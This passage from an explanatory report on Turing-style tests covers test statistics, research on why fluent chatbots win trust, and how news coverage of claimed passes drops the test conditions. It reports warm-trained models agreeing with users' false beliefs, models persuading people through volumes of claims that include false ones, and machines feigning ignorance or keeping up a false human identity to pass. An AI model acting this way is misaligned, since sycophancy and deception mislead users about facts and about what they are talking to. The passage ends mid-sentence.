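where m is the number of conversations per judge and ρ (rho) measures how alike one judge's verdicts are. If ρ is 0, a judge's verdicts are no more alike than those of strangers. If ρ is 1, each judge always gives the same verdict.

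Suppose 30 judges have five conversations each with the same machine, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 150 conversations are equivalent to 150 / 1.8, or about 83, independent ones. For a machine that wins half of them, the interval widens from about 8 points either side to nearly 11. To get the equivalent of 155 independent conversations, the evaluator needs 155 × 1.8 = 279, or 56 judges with five conversations each. The evaluator can estimate ρ from a pilot study.

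Letting each judge meet each machine only once is simpler. Jones and Bergen came close to this. Their interrogators played four games, but met the persona versions of GPT-4.5 and Llama no more than once each. But human witnesses also played four games, so one dull witness could have given the same machine several wins. Segersven and Henttonen collected 178 opinions during their games, but gave each of the 36 judges a single score before comparing the average with chance. Treating the 178 opinions as independent would have made the result look more precise than it was.

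### Choosing the best of many prompts

An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports only the best score will usually overstate the machine's true rate. Suppose the true rate is 40 per cent with each of five prompts, and each prompt gets 30 conversations. Each prompt has an 18 per cent chance of winning at least 15 by luck, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.825^5, or 62 per cent. On average, the best of the five will score about 50 per cent. If the evaluator runs that prompt again, its score will tend to fall back towards 40.

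The remedy is to choose the prompt with one set of conversations and test it with another. Jones and Bergen did this. They picked their persona in an exploratory study, then ran new games with students and with online participants, and later the 15-minute games. Luck in the exploratory study can't explain GPT-4.5's high scores in two later groups.

The alternative is to test all five prompts fully and demand stronger evidence from each. Dividing the 5 per cent error rate equally among them leaves 1 per cent each, and the formula then gives about 251 conversations per prompt, or 1,255 in all. Exploring with 30 conversations per prompt and confirming the best prompt with 155 new ones takes 305 in all.

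Testing several models also increases the chance that one will succeed by luck. In the 15-minute study, Jones and Bergen adjusted for having two models with personas. For the claim that GPT-5 did better than humans, the adjustment raised the P value from 0.023 to 0.05. For the claim that interrogators could identify GPT-5, it lowered the P value from 0.99 to 0.49. A low P value helps the machine in the first case and hurts it in the second, so both adjustments rightly make it harder for the machine to succeed.

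### Judges who guess

If judges aren't trying, more conversations only make a wrong answer more precise, so an evaluator who uses a margin still needs a control system.

The control's score also limits how much guessing there could have been. ELIZA won 11 of 60 games against students, or 18 per cent. If a fraction g of the interrogators guessed, their guesses alone would have given ELIZA a win rate of g × 50 per cent, so g can't have been much more than 37 per cent. If 37 per cent did guess, Llama's 45 per cent would combine 50 per cent from the guessers with about 43 per cent from everyone else. Guessing could therefore have raised Llama's rate by two or three points, a sizeable part of a 10-point margin. The real increase is probably smaller, since some interrogators had reasons for choosing ELIZA. Evaluators should also set a maximum score for the control beforehand, and discard the whole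 test if the control exceeds it.

### Registering the plan

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting any data. Without it, an evaluator can keep adding conversations until the machine passes, drop inconvenient judges or switch from a two-sided test to a one-sided one without readers knowing. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses for each of their three studies. Segersven and Henttonen registered their pass criterion and kept to it. But the Finnish test shows that a registered rule can still be too lenient, so the plan also needs a strict margin and a sample large enough to test it.

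Before the first conversation, an evaluator should:

- State the claim, the pass mark and whether it needs a lower limit, an upper limit or both.
- Choose the margin and explain why a shortfall of that size would not matter.
- Calculate the number of conversations for each machine and prompt, and add enough to cover exclusions.
- Let each judge meet each machine once, or multiply the sample by the design effect.
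- Choose the prompt in a separate pilot, then leave it alone.
- Include a control system and set the score above which the test is void.
- Write down the rules for excluding conversations, handling undecided verdicts and stopping.
- Register the plan publicly.

Afterwards, the evaluator should:

- Report wins and totals as well as percentages, with a confidence interval for each machine.
- Give one of three verdicts: passed within the margin, fell short, or not settled.
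- Report every prompt and model tried, including those that did badly.
- Publish the transcripts and verdicts, if the participants consent, so that others can check the calculation.

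## How fluent conversation raises trust

People can trust a machine without taking it for a person. ELIZA rarely passes for human in modern tests, yet in the 1960s people who knew it was a program wanted to confide in it. Researchers have proposed several reasons why smooth conversation makes people more willing to rely on a machine. People may believe a statement because it is easy to read, mistake a confident or long answer for a competent one, respond to social cues, or think the machine has a mind. There is good experimental evidence that long, informative answers persuade people, whether or not the information is correct. The evidence that a humanlike manner persuades them is mixed.

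### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program did little more than search the user's sentence for a keyword, break the sentence up with a rule attached to that keyword, and fit the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", a rule picked out "you" and "me", kept the word between them and produced "What makes you think I hate you". If there was no keyword, the program printed a remark that would suit almost any input, or reused earlier material. Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner who understands only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and, wanting to seem sympathetic, asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

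The best-known version of Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient then credits the therapist with knowledge, insight and reasoning. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies all of these.

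In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reported that his secretary, who had long watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. He took her request as a sign of how well the program maintained its illusion. The episode is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because people also write private things in diaries, and few would want their employer to read them as they write. Some other users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

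The tendency to credit a program with understanding it doesn't have is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum later wrote that a very short encounter with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*). According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he was also shocked that therapists suggested automated therapy and that people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding ordinary language.

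He also saw limits to the illusion. He had told users to imagine a problem and talk as they would to a psychiatrist, and the replies quickly got worse when users dropped that role. He expected people to explain away some odd replies, but thought too many might destroy their whole image of their conversation partner.

Modern chatbots give users far fewer odd replies to excuse than ELIZA did. At a London meeting in October 2025, Gary Marcus called the enthusiasm for them a "profoundly dangerous echo of the ELIZA effect", as Communications of the ACM reports. But today's chatbots are often right, unlike ELIZA, which had no factual knowledge, so trusting them is not always a mistake. An experiment therefore has to distinguish justified from unjustified trust.

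### Easy reading taken for truth

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency". They propose that readers notice when a statement is easy to take in and mistake that ease for a sign that it is true. This shortcut would be sensible in much of life, since familiar statements are easy to read and many of them are true. It would fail with a machine that writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong.

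Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 medical questions that people had sent to HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them, and had GPT-3, a model long since replaced, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56 per cent of the machine's answers as high accuracy and 44 per cent as low accuracy. A low rating meant that the physicians seriously doubted an answer, not necessarily that it was wrong.

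In one experiment, 96 people read ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or the machine, without being told which. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 and said whether it was valid.

| Source of the answer | Easy to understand | Trustworthy | Called valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, high accuracy | 4.58 | 4.26 | 95% |
| Machine, low accuracy | 4.48 | 4.06 | 87% |
| Doctor | 3.97 | 3.85 | 81% |

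The low-accuracy answers scored a little higher than the doctors' on trust and validity, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants were about equally likely to say they would follow the advice, whatever its source. They were only imagining themselves as the patient, so none of them had to act on an answer.

One published example shows why the machine's answers may have been easier to follow. An American football player asked how to tape his fingers to prevent injury. The doctor warned him that tape could roll up and cut off his circulation, but the answer had misspellings and an unclosed bracket. GPT-3 wrote a few tidy sentences about taping the fingers together or taping the palms, but didn't mention the risk to circulation.

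The results fit the idea that people trust text more when it is easy to read, but they don't prove it. The answers differed in content as well as wording, and the doctors' and the machine's answers did not differ significantly on a standard readability score, though that score is based on word and sentence length and so wouldn't reflect misspellings. A direct test would give people the same advice in smooth and clumsy wording.

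### Confident wording and long answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the wording. They recruited 301 people in the United States, who knew the answers came from a language model. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since superseded.

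In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations as the models normally wrote them. On the multiple-choice questions, they were generally too confident in the models and poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they would have assigned the right one the higher probability about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which people couldn't see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations.

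In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that Steyvers and colleagues had altered to vary their confidence and length. The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Long ones had a typical length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34 words. Others gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

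People were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer or gave a longer explanation. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 25 times more likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones did, compared with there being no difference. They were more than 100 times more likely if short explanations raised confidence above that for bare answers, again compared with no difference.

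People were more confident when they read long explanations, but they were no better at spotting mistakes. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so people may have been responding to the reasons rather than the length.

Long answers are persuasive in live conversation too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a partner tried to change a participant's mind about a British policy issue, and the researchers measured the participant's agreement before and after on a 100-point scale. The partner was either a person or one of several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and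 GPT-5.4.

The models persuaded people more than 56 elite debaters did, by 4.6 points on average, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the models down and shortened their replies to match the debaters. The models lost 4.2 points, which left them level with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made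 things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The researchers changed the speed and length of the replies but did not directly change the number of claims, so other differences may have contributed. Confident wording doesn't seem to have been one of them, since the models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders and adjusting for this did not reduce the models' advantage.

Being persuaded by someone is also not quite the same as trusting them, and most of the persuasion faded. In a follow-up survey of some participants five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

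### Social cues

A chatbot that writes "I", praises a question and asks how you slept is acting like a friendly person, and people may respond to it like one out of habit. The introduction to *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, a study of how language models respond to the Rorschach inkblot test, lists first-person phrasing, affirmations and follow-up questions among the design features that can foster trust, and ELIZA used all three.

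*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) summarises earlier experiments on humanlike cues. People trusted self-driving vehicles more when these had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affects how well a vehicle drives. People were also slower to lose trust in a humanlike system after seeing it make mistakes. But in another experiment, humanlike features affected people's reported trust more than their behaviour, which depended more on whether the advice was accurate.

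The 2026 persuasion experiments also give reason to doubt that seeming human is what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened the models' replies, people rated their partner 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale but were less persuaded. They also felt less understood, by 6.8 points, and felt they had learned less, by 11.8 points. The restriction also removed information, so seeming more human might still have helped a little, but not enough to make up for that loss.

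The human persuaders' results support the same conclusion. They reported relying more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

People can also find the same partner both warm and informative. In the last of the four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. People rated the model as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to and more informative. But they gave these ratings after deciding what to donate, so some may have rated their partner highly because it had convinced them. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half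 months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Crediting the machine with a mind

People who think a machine has a mind might trust it as they would trust someone they know. Colombatto and colleagues tested this with 410 adults in the United States in the summer of 2024. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

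Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups. ChatGPT averaged 59 for intelligence, which included reasoning, memory and planning, and 12 for experience, which included happiness, fear and guilt. In a separate question, 57 per cent of participants allowed at least some possibility that it was conscious.

People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent were more likely to take its advice. Among those who credited it with little or no feeling, people who rated its intelligence ten points higher accepted conflicting advice about three percentage points more often. People who credited it with more feeling took its advice less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased. They add that feelings might matter more for advice about a relationship than for advice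 about a fact such as the population of Colombia.

The results for consciousness show why researchers should measure what people do as well as what they say. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took its advice slightly less often (−0.10). Stated trust is still informative, since people who said they trusted ChatGPT more on the quiz followed its advice more often (0.58).

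The experiment can't show that these beliefs caused people to accept or reject advice, because the researchers measured beliefs without changing them. Someone who already relied on ChatGPT might call it intelligent for that reason. People who received more accurate advice were not noticeably more willing to take it, and acceptance did not fall in the second half of the quiz despite all the wrong answers.

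### Measuring overtrust

High trust is overtrust only if the system is less reliable than people believe, so an evaluator needs to know which answers were right. The evaluator can then measure overtrust as the share of wrong answers that people accept, and undertrust as the share of right answers that they reject.

In an invented example, a railway company gives two clerks, Ruth and Owen, a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. Of its 100 answers, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The clerks don't know which are right, so for each answer they must decide whether to use it or look up the rule themselves.

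| Clerk | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 21 of 30 (70%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 0.76 |
| Owen | 7 of 30 (23%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 0.73 |

Owen passes on only a third as many mistakes as Ruth, but he also looks up 35 rules that the chatbot had right. The evaluator can separate skill from suspicion with the sensitivity index d′, as in a two-party test, by subtracting z(share of wrong answers accepted) from z(share of right answers accepted). Ruth's d′ is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76, and Owen's is 0 − (−0.73) = 0.73. They are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Owen is more suspicious. A general warning not to trust the chatbot might make Ruth as suspicious as Owen without making her any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

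An evaluator who looked only at the wrong answers accepted would always prefer the more suspicious clerk, and would most prefer one who never used the chatbot. The company should choose between the clerks by weighing the cost of a wrong refund against the time spent looking up a rule.

The averages published by Colombatto and colleagues allow an estimate of how often participants accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice when it conflicted with their own answer. Such conflicts arose in about 386 of every 1,000 decisions. Participants chose between only two countries, so either they or the advice had to be right, and the overall accuracy figures imply that the advice was right in about 192 of these cases and wrong in about 194. Participants switched to the advised answer in about 225. Their final accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points above their initial accuracy, so about 114 of the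 switches must have corrected a mistake and about 111 must have created one. They therefore accepted about 57 per cent of the wrong advice (111 of 194) and rejected about 40 per cent of the right advice (78 of 192).

A similar calculation works for the multiple-choice questions in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The models were right about half the time, and people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When people chose a different answer, the model's answer was right 39 per cent of the time. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the nearest equivalents are the low-accuracy answers that people called valid and the high-accuracy answers that they didn't.

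| Experiment | Wrong or doubtful answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, multiple choice | about 78% | about 14% | 0.3 |
| Colombatto and colleagues, conflicting advice | about 57% | about 40% | 0.1 |
| Shekar and colleagues, validity ratings | 87% | 5% | 0.5 |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks differ and people in the medical experiment gave opinions rather than acting on them. But d′ is low in every row, so people in all three experiments accepted wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones.

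Following a model that is often wrong can be reasonable for people who would do worse on their own. When people in the multiple-choice experiments overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model would have been right 39 per cent of the time. Most knew little about the subjects, so following the model was still their best option. They trusted it too much in that they felt too sure of the answers, which would matter if they could have asked an expert instead. To judge whether people rely on a system too much, an evaluator should also measure how well they do without it.

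People can judge a model's answers better when its wording reflects its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated what would happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" only when its internal confidence was low and "I am sure" only when it was high. People's confidence then matched the accuracy of the answers more closely, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because they had no better answer to give when the model was unsure.

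### Whether people knew it was a machine

Much of the evidence on trust comes from people who knew or believed they were dealing with a machine, a case a Turing-style test doesn't cover.

| Evidence | What people knew about the source |
|---|---|
| Weizenbaum's secretary | She knew that ELIZA was a program |
| Steyvers and colleagues | They knew that a language model wrote the answers |
| Colombatto and colleagues | They believed the advice came from ChatGPT, though it came from people |
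| Shekar and colleagues, trust ratings without a label | Nobody told them |
| Shekar and colleagues, trust ratings with a label | A random label named a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Nobody told them whether the partner was human |

People who don't know the source of a message don't necessarily think it is human. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask people what they thought their partner was, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Shekar and colleagues asked 98 people to guess whether each medical answer came from a doctor or a machine, and their guesses were right about half the time. But those people didn't rate how much they trusted the answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether those who guessed "doctor" trusted them more.

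The experiment with random labels gives better evidence on that question. In it, 100 people rated the same kinds of medical answer, and those who saw the label "Doctor" trusted the machine's high-accuracy answers more than those who saw "AI". The label made no detectable difference to trust in the machine's low-accuracy answers. People may therefore trust a machine somewhat more when they take it for a doctor, but the label suggests medical training as well as a human author, so the extra trust may have little to do with believing that a human wrote the answer.

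Physicians seem to rate answers lower when they know a machine wrote them. Six physicians who didn't know the source rated the machine's answers and the doctors' answers about equally. Three who did know rated the machine's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. The three weren't among the six and had already judged the machine's answers once, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap.

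People do not always discount advice they know comes from a machine, so telling them the source may not protect them from overtrust. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and the participants who believed they were getting ChatGPT's advice still accepted more than half of the wrong answers that conflicted with their own.

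## What a published pass tells people, and how to report it

Most people who hear that a machine has passed a Turing-style test will see a headline but never read a conversation from the test. A lenient pass mark could lead to misplaced trust if a system passes, the coverage leaves out the conditions, readers conclude that the system is intelligent or reliable, and some rely on it too much. There is good evidence that lenient tests produce passes, that headlines leave out conditions, and that people accept wrong answers from chatbots, but claims about what readers conclude from news of a pass are mostly conjecture.

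### How headlines lose the conditions

GPT-4.5's pass rate was 73 per cent with a persona prompt and 36 per cent without one. UC San Diego mentioned the prompt in the first of its key points, just below the headline "AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test". Flash.gr's Greek news report, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη πέρασε το τεστ Τούρινγκ*, went further, calling AI "officially more human than a human" in its headline. Rao's (2026) *AI has passed the Turing test* mentioned neither the persona nor the time limit in its headline or opening paragraph.

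Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* credits the pass to ChatGPT, an assistant that millions of people use. The system in the test was GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, which is not what someone uses when they open ChatGPT to ask about a rash.

Most of these articles do give the conditions their headlines left out. Flash.gr explains the persona and how far the scores fell without it. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) takes only two sentences to say that the programs fooled judges "when instructed to adopt a specific human personality". These examples are hand-picked, so they show that headlines can omit conditions but not how often they do.

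The same thing happened in October 2026 with Griffin, a video system from the company Tavus that talks to people face to face on a screen. *Griffin, la IA que vuelve a poner el test de Turing* (Alvy, 2026) reports that it fooled 48 per cent of participants after one minute. A Bulgarian news report, *Половината хора решиха, че говорят с човек* ("Half the people decided they were talking to a person"), opens by calling Griffin the first model in human history to pass the Turing test, but later says only that it was the first to pass in live video.

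The Bulgarian report gives no pass rate for real people on the same kind of call, so readers can't tell how close Griffin came to matching the human rate. Griffin reached about half that rate if participants recognised real people 95 per cent of the time, but nearly matched it if participants were so suspicious that they recognised only half of the real people.

Griffin's supposed first pass came 12 years after Kevin Warwick announced one for Eugene Goostman, and a few months after UC San Diego announced "the first empirical evidence" of a pass by a modern system. In between, Jones and colleagues wrote more carefully that their two-party results were a first robust pass "on some interpretations". Each claim might be true of a particular format, pass mark and standard of evidence, but without those details the claims contradict one another.

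### From the news of a pass to trust

Journalists often treat a pass as a sign of intelligence. Rao quotes The Independent's description of the test as a check on whether a machine can "show the same intelligence as a human being", and the Bulgarian report explains it similarly. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* says the 2026 result is "fundamentally altering our understanding of machine intelligence". Temtsin and colleagues say a pass also matters in commercial and legal settings as a marker of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad humanlike abilities.

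It's less clear that readers draw the same conclusion, or that they then conclude the machine is reliable. The nearest evidence is Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice slightly more often. Their view of its intelligence may not have caused them to take the advice. Even if it did, a headline that made a chatbot seem more intelligent would probably have only a small effect on what readers do.

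What people hear about a system beforehand can affect how they see it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Pataranutaporn and others told some people that a chatbot had caring motives, others that the same chatbot had manipulative motives, and others that it had none. Those who believed it cared found it more trustworthy. But hearing that a chatbot cares about you is a more direct reason to trust it than hearing that it fooled some students, so the result may not apply to a published pass.

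News of a pass could even reduce trust. Cameron Jones told UC San Diego that people meeting strangers online should be "much less confident" that they are talking to a human. He also said that the models seem very good at a game about lying, and a reader who learns this might believe less of what a chatbot writes.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to read nothing about a chatbot, a bare headline that it had passed, or a full account of the test. Everyone would then use the same chatbot to answer questions whose answers the researchers knew. If the bare headline causes overtrust, people who read it should accept more wrong answers than those who read nothing. If leaving out the test conditions causes the overtrust, people who read the full account should accept fewer wrong answers than those who read only the headline.

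### The call to retire the test

On 2 October 2025, more than 175 people met at the Royal Society in London, and over 1,000 more joined online, to mark 75 years since Turing's paper. Communications of the ACM reports that they agreed the test should be retired, because people are too easily fooled into thinking an AI system is intelligent. Wendy Hall, the computer scientist who hosted the event, said Turing "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, said a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations.

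Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, also describes a "fairly unanimous" verdict against the test. He reports an explanation by the computing pioneer Alan Kay, which draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. Someone watching a puppet show knows the puppet is made of wood but is still moved by its gestures. Similarly, a person can know a chatbot is a program and still respond to it as though it had a mind.

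The organisers' account is milder. The University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025) mentions discussion of how the test might be updated. The programme in the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025) included a panel on what a Turing test for the future should be. *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test* (Hawes, 2026), a position paper based on the meeting, sets out to explore how people might talk differently about machine intelligence and ask more of it.

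The speakers' main argument is good if a pass is meant to show intelligence, because we can learn little about a machine from people's verdicts if they readily see a mind where there is none. But if the aim is to warn of deception, the test also has to measure their gullibility. People in the three-party tests did not believe just anything, since they picked ELIZA over a real person only 23 per cent of the time.

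Gary Marcus, who also spoke at the meeting, said society was "placing truly massive bets" on AGI being close, partly because language models arguably pass the Turing test. In *The Grand AGI Delusion*, he repeated his view that reshaping the world on that premise is a mistake. Investors have many other reasons for their bets, so it is hard to say how much a pass influences them.

 Investors have many other reasons for their bets, so it is hard to say how much a pass contributes.

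Communications of the ACM links the test to dangers such as lawyers filing briefs with invented cases and chatbots encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. These harms can occur even if no chatbot passes the test. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a brief knows that it is a machine, and may never have heard of Turing. Retiring the test would stop misleading headlines about passes, but people would probably go on trusting chatbots, as they trusted ELIZA without any headlines.

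Other responses in the same month were less severe. *From Imitation to Insight*, a conference account from King's E-Lab, describes the test as "not 'dead'" but a limiting metaphor, and recommends examining how a system reaches its behaviour as well as how persuasive it is. Chace (2025) argues that the test could soon matter more than ever, as a test for consciousness. Using it that way would require even more caution about judges who readily attribute minds to things.

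### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader has heard only that a system passed the test, and wants to know whether it is reliable for some task. In an invented example, 100 of 200 systems are reliable, so before the test, a system picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable.

Under a strict pass mark, 60 of the reliable systems and 30 of the unreliable ones pass, so 67 per cent of the systems that pass are reliable. Under a lenient mark, 90 reliable and 80 unreliable systems pass, so 53 per cent are reliable. A lenient pass barely changes the odds that a system is reliable, and a user who trusts every system that passes relies on 80 unreliable ones under the lenient mark instead of 30.

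The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change a probability:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of reliable systems / pass rate of unreliable systems).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Under the strict mark it is 60 / 30 = 2, so even odds become two to one. Under the lenient mark it is 90 / 80 = 1.125, so even odds become nine to eight.

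A stricter mark helps only if it raises this ratio. If humanlikeness and reliability are unrelated, reliable and unreliable systems pass equally often under any mark, so the ratio is always 1 and a pass is no evidence of reliability. If reliable systems tend to reveal that they are machines, for instance by admitting it, the ratio falls below 1 and a pass is a reason to trust a system less.

| Invented case | Reliable systems that pass | Unreliable systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are reliable |
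|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mark | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 67% |
| Lenient mark | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 53% |
| No relationship, strict mark | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% |
| No relationship, lenient mark | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 50% |
| Reliable systems give themselves away | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 33% |

The meaning of a pass also depends on how many of the tested systems are reliable. If only 20 of the 200 are reliable, the same strict mark, with the same error rates, passes 12 of those 20 and 54 of the 180 unreliable ones. Only 18 per cent of the systems that pass are then reliable.

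Results from the three-party tests suggest that humanlikeness and reliability are only weakly related. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, though GPT-4o can answer a huge range of factual questions and ELIZA can answer none. A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate without adding any medical or legal knowledge. A few systems can't establish a general rule, but these pass rates would have badly misled a reader who used them to judge reliability.

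### Whether a stricter test would justify more trust

The case for a stricter test is that long questioning by experts can also reveal what a machine knows. Physics World's *The Turing Test 2.0* points out that a conversation can cover maths, chess and art together. Two hours with a pharmacist would show more about what a machine knows about drugs than five minutes with a student. If the human witness were also a pharmacist, the machine would have to match the witness's answers on dosages and side effects, and unreliable systems would presumably fail more often than reliable ones.

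However, the machine still has to seem human to pass, and it may do best by withholding correct answers, like Turing's machine, which makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes. If the judge asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, "no idea lol, id check the box" is more likely than the correct dose to pass for a young person's answer, but it doesn't tell someone with a headache how much they can take.

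Turing-style tests also put honest systems at a disadvantage, since developers often design language models to say that they are not human, as The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* points out. A stricter mark would favour systems that can keep up a false identity for longer, but that ability is a poor reason to trust a system's advice.

Expert questioning gives a reason for more trust only when the judges check the answers and feigning ignorance does not help the machine pass. The evidence then comes mostly from checking the answers, and judging whether the machine seems human adds little.

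The table shows why the two properties need separate tests.

| | Trustworthy for the task | Not trustworthy for the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanlike** | GPT-4 playing a young person who is bad at maths, used to write small talk for a game character | The same GPT-4 persona, used to check a tax return |
| **Not humanlike** | A pocket calculator, used for long division | ELIZA, used to look up a train time |

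### Warmth and accuracy

Making a model friendlier can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models, all since superseded, to write more warmly. They used 1,617 real conversations in which GPT-4o, instructed to keep the facts the same, had rewritten the chatbot's replies to add empathy, informal language and validation. They then asked the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

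The warm models were wrong more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

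Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but after allowing for length, the average gap fell only to 7.0 points. Most had not become less capable overall, since they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', which suggests that the warmth, rather than the training process, caused the extra errors.

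This evidence bears on Turing-style tests only indirectly. A persona in such a test is usually a prompt, and when Ibrahim and colleagues used prompts to make models warmer, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. A persona such as an introverted young person who uses slang isn't necessarily warm, either. The researchers also think a model may be able to be both warm and accurate, perhaps if it is trained on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. But the experiment shows that a change in manner can reduce accuracy without much effect on standard test scores, so a developer who adds a persona should retest the system with the persona in place.

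### What a report should state

A press release or news story about a pass should give readers enough to work out what the result means:

- The exact model, the date of the test and whether the public can use the system in that form.
- The instructions the model received, and its score without any persona.
- Who the judges were, how long they had and whether they knew that a machine might be present.
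- The pass rate next to its baseline, either 50 per cent or the human witnesses' pass rate.
- The number of conversations, the range of uncertainty and the control system's score.
- The pass mark, and whether the testers chose it before they saw the results.
- Who ran and paid for the test, especially if that company sells the system.
- What the pass is meant to show, and whether anyone checked that the machine's answers were true.

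A headline has room for only a few of these details. The most important are the model, the persona and the length of the conversation, because naming them helps stop readers from applying the result to every chatbot in every situation. The statement about accuracy belongs in the first paragraph, since that is where a reader might start to confuse a convincing machine with a dependable one.

BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* shows what can go wrong. The article itself is cautious. It mentions the young, introverted persona and says that the results have limited application to the real world. But the headline turns one model into "AI", leaves out the persona and the five-minute limit, and uses the word "reliably" about a test that didn't measure reliability. A more accurate version would be:

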